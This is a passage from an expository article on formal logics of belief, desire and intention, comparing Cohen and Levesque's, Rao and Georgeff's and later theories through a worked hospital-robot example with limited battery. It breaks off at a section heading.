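# Formal logics of goal-directed agents: objectives, strategies and coherent action

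## What do logics of goal-directed agents describe?

Logics of goal-directed agents are formal languages for stating what an agent believes, what it is trying to bring about, what it intends and what it does, with exact rules for when each statement is true. The agent can be a person, a robot or a computer program. Most of these logics go back to *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, where the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as parts of larger, partial plans of action. Bratman identified the concepts and how they relate but wrote no formal semantics, as Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) recount in *BDI Logics*. The computer scientists Phil Cohen and Hector Levesque wrote one, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff wrote another at about the same time. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the three attitudes these theories use to describe an agent.

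*Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), a textbook chapter by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, distinguishes two uses of such a logic. An agent can reason in the logic, but then the language has to be simple enough to compute with in real time. Or a designer can use the logic to specify and check the behaviour of an agent that may do no reasoning of its own. The designer can use a richer language and make fewer assumptions about how the agent is built, since words like "believes" and "intends" then describe only the agent's state and what it might do.

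### Desire and intention

*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1992), a short restatement of Bratman's 1987 theory, gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding everything at the moment of action. Deliberation takes time, and there is often little time when the moment comes. People also have to coordinate with others and among their own activities, which is hard if nothing about next Sunday is settled until Sunday.

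Desires alone cannot determine what an agent does, because they can conflict and an agent can have one without knowing how to satisfy it. Singh and colleagues describe them as tugging the agent in different directions. The agent then deliberates and selects some that are consistent and achievable, which are usually called goals. Bratman distinguishes intentions, which control conduct, from desires, which are only potential influences on action.

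Bratman illustrates the three roles he gives to intentions with an example. He is at a hotel and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. First, the intention poses a problem of means, since he has to work out how to get to the airport. Second, it works with his other intentions to filter his options. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without comparing its merits with those of the alternatives. He considers his ordinary desires only when choosing between the remaining options, a cab and a bus, where he weighs speed and convenience against cost. Third, the intention controls what he does. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one.

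For this to work, intentions must also be fairly stable. An agent who reconsidered every plan at every moment would get no use from planning, so an agent leaves plans alone by default but can still reconsider them. In a sentence from the 1987 book, quoted by Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, intentions control conduct, tend to persist once formed, and serve as a starting point for later reasoning about what to do. They shape that reasoning by posing problems and filtering options. The list that Cohen and Levesque drew from Bratman, as reproduced on the survey page *Cohen and Levesque – intention* (1994), has a different third role in place of stability, in which agents track whether their intentions succeed and try again after a failure.

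Bratman holds that an intention is a distinct state of mind that no combination of desires and beliefs amounts to. Sinhababu disagrees. On his account, a person intends an outcome if they desire it, believe that some situation will arise in which a certain behaviour would make it more likely, and would begin that behaviour without further reasoning on coming to believe that the situation had arisen. Bratman's older paper *Two Faces of Intention* describes a case that looks difficult for this account. People sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive, so the settling seems to add something that the desires and beliefs lacked. It is not clear that the case succeeds, because Sinhababu's third condition already requires the desire to be ready to produce the behaviour, which is more than a ranking of options.

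Logicians do not have to wait for this dispute to be settled. Sinhababu's claim is about how human minds realise intentions, and he grants that an artificial agent could have intentions made of something else. He also tries to explain the same facts that Bratman listed, though he doubts that all of them are present in every case. The dispute does affect whether a logic gives intention its own symbol or defines it in terms of belief and goal.

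### Objective, plan, strategy, action

The trip home separates four things that everyday talk runs together. The objective is the condition that Bratman is in San Francisco on Sunday night, however he gets there. The plan is what he has settled on so far, which is to see the friend, get to the airport somehow, and then fly. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) distinguishes a plan someone has adopted from a recipe, which is also called a "plan". A recipe is knowledge, such as knowing that a cab gets you to an airport, and someone can have it for years without going anywhere. An adopted plan involves a commitment to act. It may also be incomplete, as when someone decides to buy a book but leaves open which shop to visit and which credit card to use.

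A strategy covers the situations that may arise, including ones the traveller hopes to avoid. His strategy might be to take a cab at six if there is one, and otherwise the bus. If the airline cancels the flight, he will stay the night and take the first flight in the morning. Like a plan, a strategy can be incomplete. An action is what he does at a given moment, such as getting into the cab.

The man could have pursued the same objective with a different strategy, such as taking the bus. A stranger who watches him get into the cab learns very little about his objective, since people take cabs for many reasons. Much of the theory concerns what one may infer about an agent's objective, strategy or actions from the others, and ordinary examples leave too much unspecified for that.

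### A robot with three units of battery

A hospital robot is an example small enough to check by hand. It starts with a sample and 3 units of battery. Three conditions matter, all false at first: the robot has delivered the sample (d), it has scanned the floor (s), and it has made noise (n). The robot has four actions.

| Action | Battery cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 | d and n become true |
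| Ramp | 2 | d becomes true |
| Scan | 2 | s becomes true |
| Wait | 0 | nothing changes |

The robot can perform any action it has enough battery for, even a useless one such as riding the lift again after delivering the sample. Each action takes one time step and always has the listed result. Nobody else interferes, and nothing recharges the battery. Once d, s or n is true, it stays true. Unless stated otherwise, the robot's beliefs about all of this are correct and complete.

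The robot's objectives are d and s, and it has no objective about noise. Taking the lift and scanning, in either order, uses 1 + 2 = 3 units of power, which is all the robot has. Taking the ramp and scanning would use 2 + 2 = 4 units, one more than it has. Either route is fine if only the sample matters, but only the lift leaves enough power to scan the floor.

### Possible worlds and belief

To say what an agent believes, logicians use possible worlds. A world, in this technical sense, is a complete way things might be, at least as far as the chosen vocabulary goes. Along with the worlds comes an accessibility relation for each agent, which links a world w to every world that the agent, in w, regards as possible. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give the rule that does the work. Writing B p for "the agent believes p":

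B p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w.

In one example, Alice and Bob are to meet at a coffeehouse at noon for a job interview. Ten minutes beforehand, each knows whether he or she will be on time, but not whether the other will. There are four possible worlds: both are on time, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. Suppose that both will in fact be on time. The worlds accessible to Alice are then "both" and "only Alice". She is on time in each, so she believes that she will be on time. Bob is on time in only one, so she believes neither that he will be on time nor that he will be late.

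The rule also handles beliefs about beliefs. Bob's accessible worlds are "both" and "only Bob". In the first, Alice believes that she is on time, and in the second, she believes that she is late. Bob therefore believes that Alice is right about whether she is on time, although he has no belief either way.

So far, an agent can believe a contradiction. If no world is accessible from w, then every statement is trivially true in all accessible worlds, so the agent believes everything. The standard logic of belief rules this out with the first of three conditions on the accessibility relation.

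- Seriality: from every world at least one world is accessible. This gives consistency, B p → ¬B ¬p. An agent that believes p does not also believe its opposite, since p and not-p cannot both be true at the world that seriality guarantees.
- Transitivity: if u is accessible from w and v from u, then v is accessible from w. This gives positive introspection, B p → B B p. Whatever the agent believes, it believes that it believes.
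- The Euclidean condition: if u and v are both accessible from w, then v is accessible from u. This gives negative introspection, ¬B p → B ¬B p. If the agent lacks the belief that p, some accessible world v makes p false; v is then accessible from every accessible world u, so at each of them the agent lacks the belief too.

The logic with all three is called KD45. For a single agent, Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* uses a simpler model, a single non-empty set of worlds that the agent considers possible. The real world may lie outside this set, in which case the agent can be wrong. Knowledge also requires every world to be accessible from itself, which ensures that whatever the agent knows is true.

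(Singh and colleagues list "symmetric" where the other authors have "transitive". That must be a slip. A relation that is serial, symmetric and Euclidean makes every world accessible from itself, so no agent could ever hold a false belief.)

Under the possible-worlds rule, an agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes, because if p and "p implies q" are true at every accessible world, so is q. A robot that believes the entries in the table also believes that ramp plus scan exceeds its battery, even if no part of its program has done the sum. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and no real agent has it. Singh and colleagues add that negative introspection is a particularly strong assumption for limited agents. Listing the agent's beliefs explicitly, as sentences, avoids omniscience, but by their account the lists do not naturally support inferences from one attitude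 to another. Such approaches therefore attracted little attention, and possible worlds have remained the usual tool. The same rule is used for goals and intentions, with a different relation picking out the worlds that fit what the agent wants or intends.

### Linear and branching time

An objective concerns the future, so the logic needs a way to represent time. Temporal logic uses the same framework of worlds and accessibility just described. The worlds represent moments, as Goranko and Rumberg explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, and "accessible" means "later".

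In linear time the moments form a single line, such as the successive states in one run of a program. Three operators cover most needs:

- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment.
- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment from now up to that one.

F and G can be defined from U. F p is "true until p", and G p is "not eventually not-p". Suppose the robot scans, then takes the lift, then waits forever. In this sequence F d holds, and so does ¬d U s, because the scan comes before the delivery. G ¬n fails at the second step.

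Authors differ over details that matter in proofs. Philosophers tend to exclude the present from the future, so "eventually" means strictly later, while computer scientists usually include it, as above. Singh and colleagues' clause for "p until q" also requires p to be true at the final moment, when q is true. Under that clause, "undelivered until delivered" can never hold, because d would have to be both true and false at the same moment.

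A single line suits an account of what happens, but an agent that is still deciding has several futures. Branching time represents these as a tree in which each moment has one past and may have many continuations. A path is one complete course of events from a given moment onward, and "eventually d" may hold on one path and fail on another. Arthur Prior, who founded temporal logic, considered two ways to deal with this. Either "it will be that d" means that d comes about on every path through the present, or it has a truth value only once somebody specifies a path. The second way proved more useful, because one can then add separate symbols for the choice of path:

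- E φ, "on some path": φ holds on at least one path from the present moment.
- A φ, "on all paths": φ holds on every path from the present moment.

Path quantifiers let a logic express possibility. Linear temporal logic cannot express "from any state it is possible to get to a restart state", as Endriss points out in *Temporal Logic and Model Checking* (2006), because a linear formula implicitly applies to all paths and cannot state that some path has a property.

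These symbols combine with the ones for attitudes. Singh and colleagues describe someone who wants to win the lottery, intends to buy a ticket and does not believe they will win. Their formula joins a desire for A F win, an intention that E F buy, and the absence of a belief that A F win. The last part means only that the person does not believe winning is inevitable, which is true of most ticket buyers. The choice of A or E, and where it is placed, can change a formula's meaning considerably.

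An agent cannot always select a single branch of the tree by its own action. In an example from the same chapter, one agent can do a or b while a second agent does c or d at the same time, so there are four branches. If the first agent does a, two branches remain possible, and the second agent's action determines which one occurs. The robot, by contrast, acts alone and its actions have fixed results, so each choice of action selects exactly one branch.

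### The robot's tree

At the root the robot has 3 units and d, s and n are all false. Four branches leave it.

- Wait leads to a moment just like the root, one step later, with the same four branches.
- Lift leads to a moment with 2 units where d and n are true. From there a scan uses up the battery and makes s true as well. The ramp would also use it up, to no purpose, and another lift ride would leave 1 unit.
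- Ramp leads to a moment with 1 unit where only d is true. The robot can now afford the lift or a wait, and no scan.
- Scan leads to a moment with 1 unit where only s is true. From there the lift makes d and n true and empties the battery.

Waiting is possible everywhere, even with an empty battery, so every path goes on for ever.

The first formula, E F (d ∧ s), means that on some path the robot eventually has both delivered the sample and scanned the floor. It is true at the root, where the path lift, scan, wait, wait and so on is a witness. It is false just after the ramp. The robot has delivered the sample by then, but its one remaining unit is not enough for a scan, so it cannot scan the floor on any path from there.

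The formula A F d, "on all paths the robot eventually delivers the sample", is false at the root because on one path the robot waits forever. The tree contains everything the robot can do but no information about what it is trying to do, so it gives no basis for preferring the useful paths to the idle one.

The third formula, A G ((d ∧ s) → n), means that on all paths, at every moment, if the sample is delivered and the floor scanned, then there has been noise. At any moment when d and s are both true, the scan has taken 2 of the 3 units, which leaves at most 1 for the delivery. The ramp takes 2, so the robot must have used the lift, which makes noise. The formula is therefore true at the root. The robot can deliver the sample quietly, by taking the ramp and then waiting, and it can scan the floor quietly, but it cannot do both quietly.

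## What turns a goal into an intention?

Having a goal is not enough for having an intention, because an agent can choose an objective and then forget it, or keep it in mind and never act on it. The two founding theories differ over what else is needed. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define intention as a goal that the agent means to achieve through its own action and keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a primitive with its own symbol and its own accessible worlds, and state how these worlds must fit the agent's goals and beliefs.

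### Intention as a lasting goal

Time is linear in Cohen and Levesque's logic. Each world is one complete sequence of events, and several worlds are accessible to an agent that is unsure what will happen. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) sets out their formulas in full. One relation picks out the worlds the agent believes possible, and a second picks out the worlds it has chosen. Cohen and Levesque write GOAL p when p is true in every chosen world. Meyer and colleagues write this as PREF p and call it realistic preference, which is the less misleading name.

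The preference is realistic because every chosen world must also be a believed one. An agent cannot choose a future that it thinks will not happen. But if p is true in all the believed worlds, it is also true in all the chosen ones, since they are among them. Belief therefore implies preference:

B p → PREF p

The robot believes that it has 3 units of battery, so it "prefers" having 3 units. Here "prefers" means only that the robot has 3 units in every world it chooses, whether or not it wants that amount. It can still prefer to have a different amount later.

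Suppose the robot has decided only to scan first. (It cannot be completely undecided, because Cohen and Levesque assume that an agent always has a belief about which single action it will perform next.) Its believed worlds are the paths that begin with a scan. The scan leaves 1 unit, so on most of these paths the robot eventually takes the lift, and on one it waits forever. The robot chooses the paths on which it takes the lift. PREF F d is then true although B F d is false. Noise also occurs on every chosen path, but whether the robot must intend it is a separate question.

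The next step is the achievement goal, a preference for something that the agent believes is not yet the case:

LATER p = ¬p ∧ F p

AGOAL p = PREF LATER p ∧ B ¬p

AGOAL d is true at the start and after the scan. It is false after the lift ride, when the robot no longer believes that the sample is undelivered. The definition excludes present facts such as the battery level, but not future events that the agent regards as certain. For example, an agent that believes at night that the sun will rise has, under this definition, an achievement goal that the sun be up.

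A persistent goal adds commitment. Let BEFORE(q, r) mean that if r ever becomes true, q has become true by then.

PGOAL p = AGOAL p ∧ BEFORE(B p ∨ B G ¬p, ¬PREF LATER p)

An agent with goal p will not drop it until it believes that p is true or never will be. A relativised version of this condition also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for it lapses.

The robot's state at the start doesn't settle whether PGOAL d is true. Suppose two robots have the same beliefs and preferences, and both scan. One then takes the lift. The other loses interest in the sample, though it knows it could still make the delivery. At the start, d was a persistent goal of the first robot but not of the second, even if no inspection at that moment could have told them apart. As Creel notes, an agent need not be aware of the BEFORE clause, so it can be wrong about its own commitments.

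The definition also causes trouble when an agent will never find out whether it has succeeded. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a general sends a message and believes he will never know whether it arrived. He has the achievement goal that it arrive, and believes he will never be able to give that goal up. Herzig and Longin therefore change the definition to PREF F B p ∧ ¬B p, so that the agent aims to reach a state in which it believes p. Under this definition, the general's goal does not count as an achievement goal.

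An intention is a persistent goal to have done something in a particular way. For an action a, HAPPENS a means that a is about to happen, and DONE a means that it has just happened. The expression "a; b" means a followed by b. A test, written "p?", takes no time and succeeds if p is true at that point. The agent performs all the actions below.

INTEND a = PGOAL DONE((B HAPPENS a)?; a)

To intend an action is to be committed to having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. This rules out doing it unawares. For a condition p, such as having delivered the sample, the formula is longer:

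INTEND p = PGOAL ∃e DONE([B ∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?) ∧ ¬PREF ¬HAPPENS(e; p?)]?; e; p?)

The agent is committed to having brought about p by some course of action e. Just before e, it must have believed that something it was going to do would lead to p, and its preferences must not have excluded e as the way to bring about p. The agent does not have to foresee e exactly. INTEND d is true of the first robot at the start, provided the robot will know what it is doing when it takes the lift. The formula is still true after the scan, but false after delivery.

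The clause about preferences deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man sets out to kill his uncle, becomes so agitated on the drive that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. He believed he would do something that would kill his uncle, but the futures he had chosen did not include the accident, so he did not do what he intended.

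The formula works less well for the sunrise. Creel remarks that the semantics contains no causal links between actions and conditions. If a robot waits until dawn, knowing throughout that dawn is coming, the formula implies that it intended the sunrise, because the sun is up after it acts, it believed beforehand that this would happen, and its preferences did not exclude it.

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger later wrote a paper with the same title as the thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. It goes through the criteria that Cohen and Levesque set for a theory of intention. The first three are the roles that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman.

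- Intentions pose problems of means.
- Intentions filter other intentions. If the robot intends to scan and always believes that the ramp makes scanning impossible, it cannot intend to take the ramp and then scan.
- Agents track their success. If the lift doors jam, the robot believes neither that it has delivered the sample nor that it never will, so it keeps the goal and can try again.
- An agent believes that what it intends is possible.
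- It does not believe that it will never do what it intends.
- In some circumstances it believes that it will in fact do it.
- It need not intend all the results that it expects.

Cohen and Levesque also prove a result about futile intentions. The robot could not intend to deliver the sample if it believed that a nurse was going to deliver it and that no sample can be delivered twice.

### Intention as a third set of worlds

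Rao and Georgeff use branching time, so each world is a time tree. The branches within a tree are the courses of action open to the agent, and if several trees are accessible, the agent does not know which situation it is in. They compare this with a decision tree, where the branches at a chance node correspond to different worlds and the branches at a decision node to choices within one world. They also label each step of a tree with an event and whether it succeeded or failed. The world ends up in a different state depending on whether a thief robs a bank, tries and fails, or never tries.

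Each possible world is a whole tree. At each moment, three relations, one each for belief, goal and intention, link the agent's world to other such trees. The operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND follow the usual possible-worlds rule, so the agent believes a formula if it is true in every world that the belief relation links to, and likewise for goals and intentions.

The relations are connected through sub-worlds. A sub-world is a tree with some of its branches cut off and everything else left as it was, including which statements are true at each remaining moment. Rao and Georgeff require two things:

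- For every belief-accessible tree, some goal-accessible tree is a sub-world of it.
- For every goal-accessible tree, some intention-accessible tree is a sub-world of it.

The agent thus starts from what it thinks it could do, cuts this down to the futures it wants, and cuts those down again to the ones it commits itself to. The robot, which knows its situation exactly, has one belief-accessible tree with all the paths in it. Let its goal-accessible tree contain two paths, lift then scan and scan then lift, each followed by waiting. Its intention-accessible tree contains only the second. (The goal tree cannot allow any amount of waiting before the work is done, because it would then also contain the path on which the robot waits for ever.)

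| Formula at the start | BEL | GOAL | INTEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| E F d: it can deliver the sample | true | true | true |
| A F d: it is certain to deliver the sample | false | true | true |
| A(¬d U s): it is certain to scan before delivering | false | false | true |

In the last row, the robot's intention settles the order of the two jobs, which its goals leave open. The robot has not had to maintain anything over time, so INTEND describes its state at this moment. Persistence comes from separate commitment rules, which can differ from agent to agent.

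The sub-world condition gives a principle that links goals to beliefs:

GOAL(E φ) → BEL(E φ)

Every belief-accessible tree has a goal-accessible sub-world. If E φ is a goal, φ holds on some path in that sub-world. A sub-world only removes paths, so the same path is also in the larger tree, and E φ is true there. The robot therefore cannot have as a goal the option of delivering and scanning in silence, because it knows there is no path on which it does this. The argument fails for statements about all paths, because removing paths can make certain what was only possible before. This is why A F d is a goal of the robot's but not a belief. By an analogous principle, an agent that intends E φ also has E φ as a goal.

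Rao and Georgeff add axioms under which an agent with a goal or intention believes that it has it, so the robot cannot be mistaken about its commitment in the way Creel described. Another axiom requires an agent that intends a single action to attempt it.

### Three kinds of realism

Rao and Georgeff call their condition strong realism to distinguish it from Cohen and Levesque's realism. Meyer and colleagues instead use "strong" for Cohen and Levesque's condition and contrast it with Sadek's weak realism. The table uses Rao and Georgeff's names.

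| Condition | Requirement | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Every goal world is a belief world | Preferring p while believing only that p may happen | Believing p without preferring p |
| Strong realism (Rao and Georgeff) | Every belief world has a goal sub-world | Believing φ without having φ as a goal | Having an option as a goal without believing that one has it |
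| Weak realism (Sadek) | At least one world is both | Believing p without preferring p | Preferring p while believing not-p |

Realism, weak realism and strong realism differ in what they allow if the robot does not know whether the lift works. If the lift is broken, the robot has too little power for both jobs. Realism and weak realism allow the robot to choose futures in which the lift works and the robot does both jobs. Strong realism does not, because the robot would need a suitable sub-world for each situation it considers possible, and the tree with the broken lift has no path on which the robot does both jobs.

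Strong realism seems too strict for people, who apply for jobs without knowing whether the post is still open, and we naturally say that getting the job is their goal. But it suits an agent that must be able to rely on its goals when it plans, since a robot that counts on a lift without knowing whether it is available may waste its battery.

An advantage of strong realism is that an agent can believe something without having it as a goal. But Rao and Georgeff get this result in an odd way. In the robot's model above, the goal tree agrees with the belief tree about the battery, so "the battery holds 3 units" is a goal, as it is for Cohen and Levesque. Removing this goal requires adding another goal-accessible tree in which the battery holds some other amount. The condition allows this because it requires a goal tree for every belief tree but not the reverse. Rao and Georgeff's proof uses such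 extra trees, which need not be sub-worlds of anything the agent believes possible. It is hard to see what these trees represent in an agent whose goals are supposed to be realistic. Sadek's condition likewise lets chosen worlds lie outside the believed ones.

Strong realism permits some goals that weak realism forbids, so the names "strong" and "weak" do not rank the conditions on a single scale. The robot believes that it could wait forever, so it believes that A F d is false. Strong realism still lets it have A F d as a goal, but weak realism, applied to the same trees, would not. Meyer and colleagues trace such differences to how the theories model time. Cohen and Levesque assume one real future and an agent that is unsure which it is, whereas Rao and Georgeff assume that the future itself branches.

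### Does persistence guarantee success?

Cohen and Levesque prove a theorem they call "from persistence to eventualities". Suppose that p is an agent's persistent goal, that the agent is never wrong when it believes p, and that it will not come to believe that p is impossible before it drops the goal. Then p will come true.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh found this unacceptable. In a passage that Creel quotes, Singh imagines having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never loses hope and can reliably recognise whether Kohl is there, the theorem implies that Kohl will get there, even if neither of them tries and Kohl doesn't know about the goal.

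The assumption responsible is one that Cohen and Levesque call "no infinite persistence":

F ¬PREF LATER p

The theorem follows in a few steps, none involving an action, from the assumption that every agent eventually stops preferring that p come true later. This assumption seems harmless because nobody pursues anything for ever. It means that the agent will drop the goal at some point. Because the goal is persistent, the agent must by then have believed that p was true or that p was impossible. It never believed p impossible, so it believed that p was true. It is never wrong about this, so p was true.

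(As Creel writes the theorem, the condition about not losing hope is a negated BEFORE, which is false unless the agent drops the goal at some time. Strictly, then, the formula is valid even without the assumption. The assumption is what allows one to apply it to everybody who never loses hope.)

Now consider a robot that keeps delivery as a persistent goal but waits for ever. It has a full battery, so it correctly believes that delivery remains possible. The robot's tree contains a path on which it waits for ever and the sample is never delivered. Cohen and Levesque's theory excludes this robot by assumption, although a badly written program could behave this way.

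Rao and Georgeff adopt a similar axiom, that an agent inevitably drops every intention at some time. From this they prove that an agent that keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded will come to believe so, and will succeed if its beliefs are true. They concede that this result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally, and prove another theorem about agents that perform only intended actions and keep their relevant beliefs while doing so. Singh's chapter *Combining Intentions and Know-How* rejects their result along with Cohen and Levesque's. The objection does not count against defining intention in terms of other attitudes, because Rao and Georgeff's theory, which leaves intention undefined, has the same problem.

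Singh's other two objections do concern the definition. First, it prevents an agent from intending to repeat what it has just done. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes false, but an agent that has just knowingly ridden the lift believes that the goal of having done so is already true. Second, the definition requires an agent to believe, before it starts, that it is about to perform the whole of an intended action. Singh describes a cafeteria worker with one order for tea and one for coffee, who picks up a cup before deciding which to pour. Under the definition, he does not intentionally perform the sequence "pick up a cup, pour coffee, take it to the table", because he did not believe at the start that he was about to do all of it.

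### Commitment with expectation

Creel and colleagues answer these objections by splitting intention in two. An agent weakly intends p if it has a persistent goal of having brought about p by some action of its own. It strongly intends p if, in addition, it believes of a particular course of action that it is about to happen and will lead to p:

WEAK p = PGOAL ∃a DONE(a; p?)

STRONG p = WEAK p ∧ ∃e B HAPPENS(e; p?)

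The cafeteria worker weakly intends to serve both drinks, and strongly intends to serve one of them once he knows which. The robot weakly intends to deliver the sample when it has decided only to scan first, and strongly intends to deliver it once it is about to take the lift.

Creel and colleagues add an expected outcome to each intended action, so the agent is committed to doing the action with a certain result. Their language cannot quantify over formulas, so they represent the outcome as a set of worlds. An agent can then repeat an action if the second performance has a different purpose. A lumberjack who swings twice intends a deeper cut the second time, and someone who rings an alarm again intends to warn whoever is within earshot now. This works for the examples, but it means that an agent can never do the same thing twice for exactly the same result.

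They assume no infinite deferral instead of no infinite persistence. An agent with a persistent goal will at some time strongly intend it, unless the agent comes to believe the goal is impossible. If the agent is also right about what its action will achieve, it succeeds by acting. The new assumption still excludes the robot that waits for ever, but now by explicitly ruling out procrastination.

The repair does not explain why a workable plan should turn up. Singh, who hopes Kohl will reach the summit, would at some point have to believe that he was about to do something that would put Kohl there, and the theory gives no reason to expect this. Creel and colleagues acknowledge a further problem in Chisholm's case, where the nephew fulfils his weak intention by accident, although he had no strong intention to kill his uncle in that way. A strong intention also requires the agent to be certain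 of success, which a footballer taking a difficult shot is not.

Singh's remedy is to combine intention with know-how, the ability to force a result by choosing suitable actions. "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence," he writes in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*. In his theory, an agent succeeds if it has a strategy for p, knows how to carry it out, and performs one of the actions that the strategy selects. This seems the better answer because it identifies what is missing in the case of the idle robot, which is able to deliver the sample but does not use that ability.

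### Is intention reducible?

Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising in a theory based on Bratman, who had argued that intention does not reduce to belief and desire. Rao and Georgeff follow Bratman and treat intention as basic.

The conflict with Bratman is smaller than it looks. PREF describes consistent, realistic futures that the agent has already chosen, rather than desires in Bratman's sense, so it already includes much of what distinguishes intention from desire. The rest comes from how preferences last over time. Bratman could accept all this and still deny that an agent's desires and beliefs at a given moment add up to an intention.

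Defining intention avoids adding another basic operator, and Creel points out that each additional one makes a logic harder to handle. A definition also explains more. Cohen and Levesque can derive that agents do not intend what they believe impossible, whereas Rao and Georgeff have to impose conditions on their trees to get the corresponding result. Their semantics does not otherwise explain what makes a tree intention-accessible.

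The case of the two robots favours Rao and Georgeff. For Cohen and Levesque, the robot that lost interest after the scan never intended to deliver the sample, whereas for Rao and Georgeff it may well have intended to and then followed a lax commitment rule. Rao and Georgeff's description is closer to how people talk about someone who gave up, and to Bratman's view that an agent can reconsider its intentions. The relativised definition helps only if someone can state in advance the agent's possible reasons for giving up. Singh, in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, wants a theory of commitment to relate it to the rationality of limited agents, and objects to Cohen and Levesque's definition of commitment. Rao and Georgeff's choice is better for comparing more and less stubborn agents, because their notion of intention applies to all of them.

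### Starting from actions or from choices

KARO, short for Knowledge, Ability, Result and Opportunity, is a framework based on dynamic logic, which has formulas for what is true after an action. Meyer and colleagues define its main notions as follows:

- An agent *can* do α with result φ if it knows that it has the ability and the opportunity to do α, and that φ may result (or will, if α has only one possible outcome).
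- A condition φ is a *goal* if φ is false, the agent desires it, and the agent could bring it about by some finite sequence of actions.
- An agent *possibly intends* α for φ if it can do α with result φ and knows that φ is a goal.

Kohl's ascent is not a goal under this definition, because nothing Singh can do leads to it. The robot possibly intends the lift for d, and also possibly intends the ramp for d. To turn a possible intention α into a commitment, the robot must perform a special action, *commit*, which adds α to its agenda. Another action, *uncommit*, removes α, but the robot cannot perform *uncommit* while it still possibly intends α for any purpose.

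KARO defines possible intention and treats commitment as a stored record, so it falls between the two founding theories. A program can inspect its agenda but not the endless future that PGOAL refers to. The rule for uncommitting is rigid, however. If the robot commits to the ramp and then remembers the scan, it cannot drop the commitment, because the ramp would still deliver the sample.

Logics of "seeing to it that" (STIT) leave out the names of actions and describe only what an agent's present choice guarantees. A choice is a set of possible histories, and the agent sees to it that φ if φ holds on all the histories in the set. The robot can see to it that d if one of its available choices guarantees d, but whether it does so depends on which history is the actual one. After the scan, the robot sees to it that d is true at the next moment on the history where it takes the lift, but not on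 a history where it waits. Jan Broersen's version, in which choices take effect one step later, adds knowledge to describe doing something knowingly. Under one of its principles, an agent cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment unless the outcome is already settled.

Semmling and Wansing, whose system Meyer and colleagues also present, add belief, desire and intention to STIT as basic operators and place very few conditions on them. An agent cannot intend a contradiction, and no two of its intentions may be incompatible. The robot could therefore have three separate intentions, to deliver the sample, to scan the floor and to make no noise, even if it cannot fulfil all three together, because any two of them are compatible.

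## Must an agent intend the foreseen results of its actions?

A robot intends to deliver the sample and scan the floor. It knows that it will make noise, because it must take the noisy lift to have enough battery for both jobs. It has no objective about noise, so it seems to foresee the noise without intending it. Many logics of intention nevertheless imply that it intends the noise. Rao and Georgeff call this the side-effect problem.

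The usual example comes from Cohen and Levesque. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. Bratman's example, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, has two bombers who want to weaken an enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. Strategic Bomber expects the children's deaths but, unlike Terror Bomber, does not intend them. The moral principle of double effect might permit Strategic Bomber's mission but not Terror Bomber's. Bratman sets this principle aside, in a passage The Information Philosopher also quotes, since one can accept the psychological distinction without giving it so much moral weight.

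The roles that intentions play explain the distinction. The robot does not look for ways to make noise, and it does not reject a plan for being too quiet. If the lift ran silently one day, the robot would not try again to make noise.

### Four kinds of closure

Under a closure principle, an agent that intends one thing must also intend certain related things. Four such principles matter here. In them, I p means "the agent intends p".

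- Logical consequence: if q follows from p by logic alone, an agent that intends p intends q.
- Logical equivalence: if p and q follow from each other by logic alone, an agent that intends one intends the other.
- Believed effects: if an agent intends p and believes that q will be true whenever p is, B A G(p → q), it intends q.
- Necessary means: if an agent intends p and believes that q is a necessary means to p, it intends q.

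Most authors want an agent's intentions to be closed under necessary means. Bratman calls this means-ends coherence, as Singh recounts in the chapter *Intentions* (1994). A traveller who intends to be at the airport, but never intends any way of getting there, will miss the flight. Intending side effects doesn't help the agent in this way, and Bratman considers it irrational because it would distract the agent from what it really intends.

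*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why the other principles fail. One is ignorance. Someone can intend to eat a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, which is often made from animal products, because they have never heard of it. The other is lack of control, since an agent can intend only what it believes it controls. Suppose a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He agrees to the treatment, intending to save his teeth with 50% probability but not to lose them with 50% probability, although he knows the two descriptions are equivalent. Similarly, a citizen who knows that the monarch always spends taxes on ceremonies may intend to pay hers without intending to fund any ceremonies.

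An agent's beliefs about when things happen are not enough to distinguish a means from a side effect. Let r stand for "the robot has ridden the lift". Every ride is noisy, and the robot can make noise only by riding the lift, so r and n are true at exactly the same moments in its tree. The robot knows this. It should intend r, because the lift is its only means of doing both jobs, but it need not intend n. To handle this case correctly, a logic must treat r and n differently even though they are true at the same moments in every possible course of events.

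### What the possible-worlds rule implies

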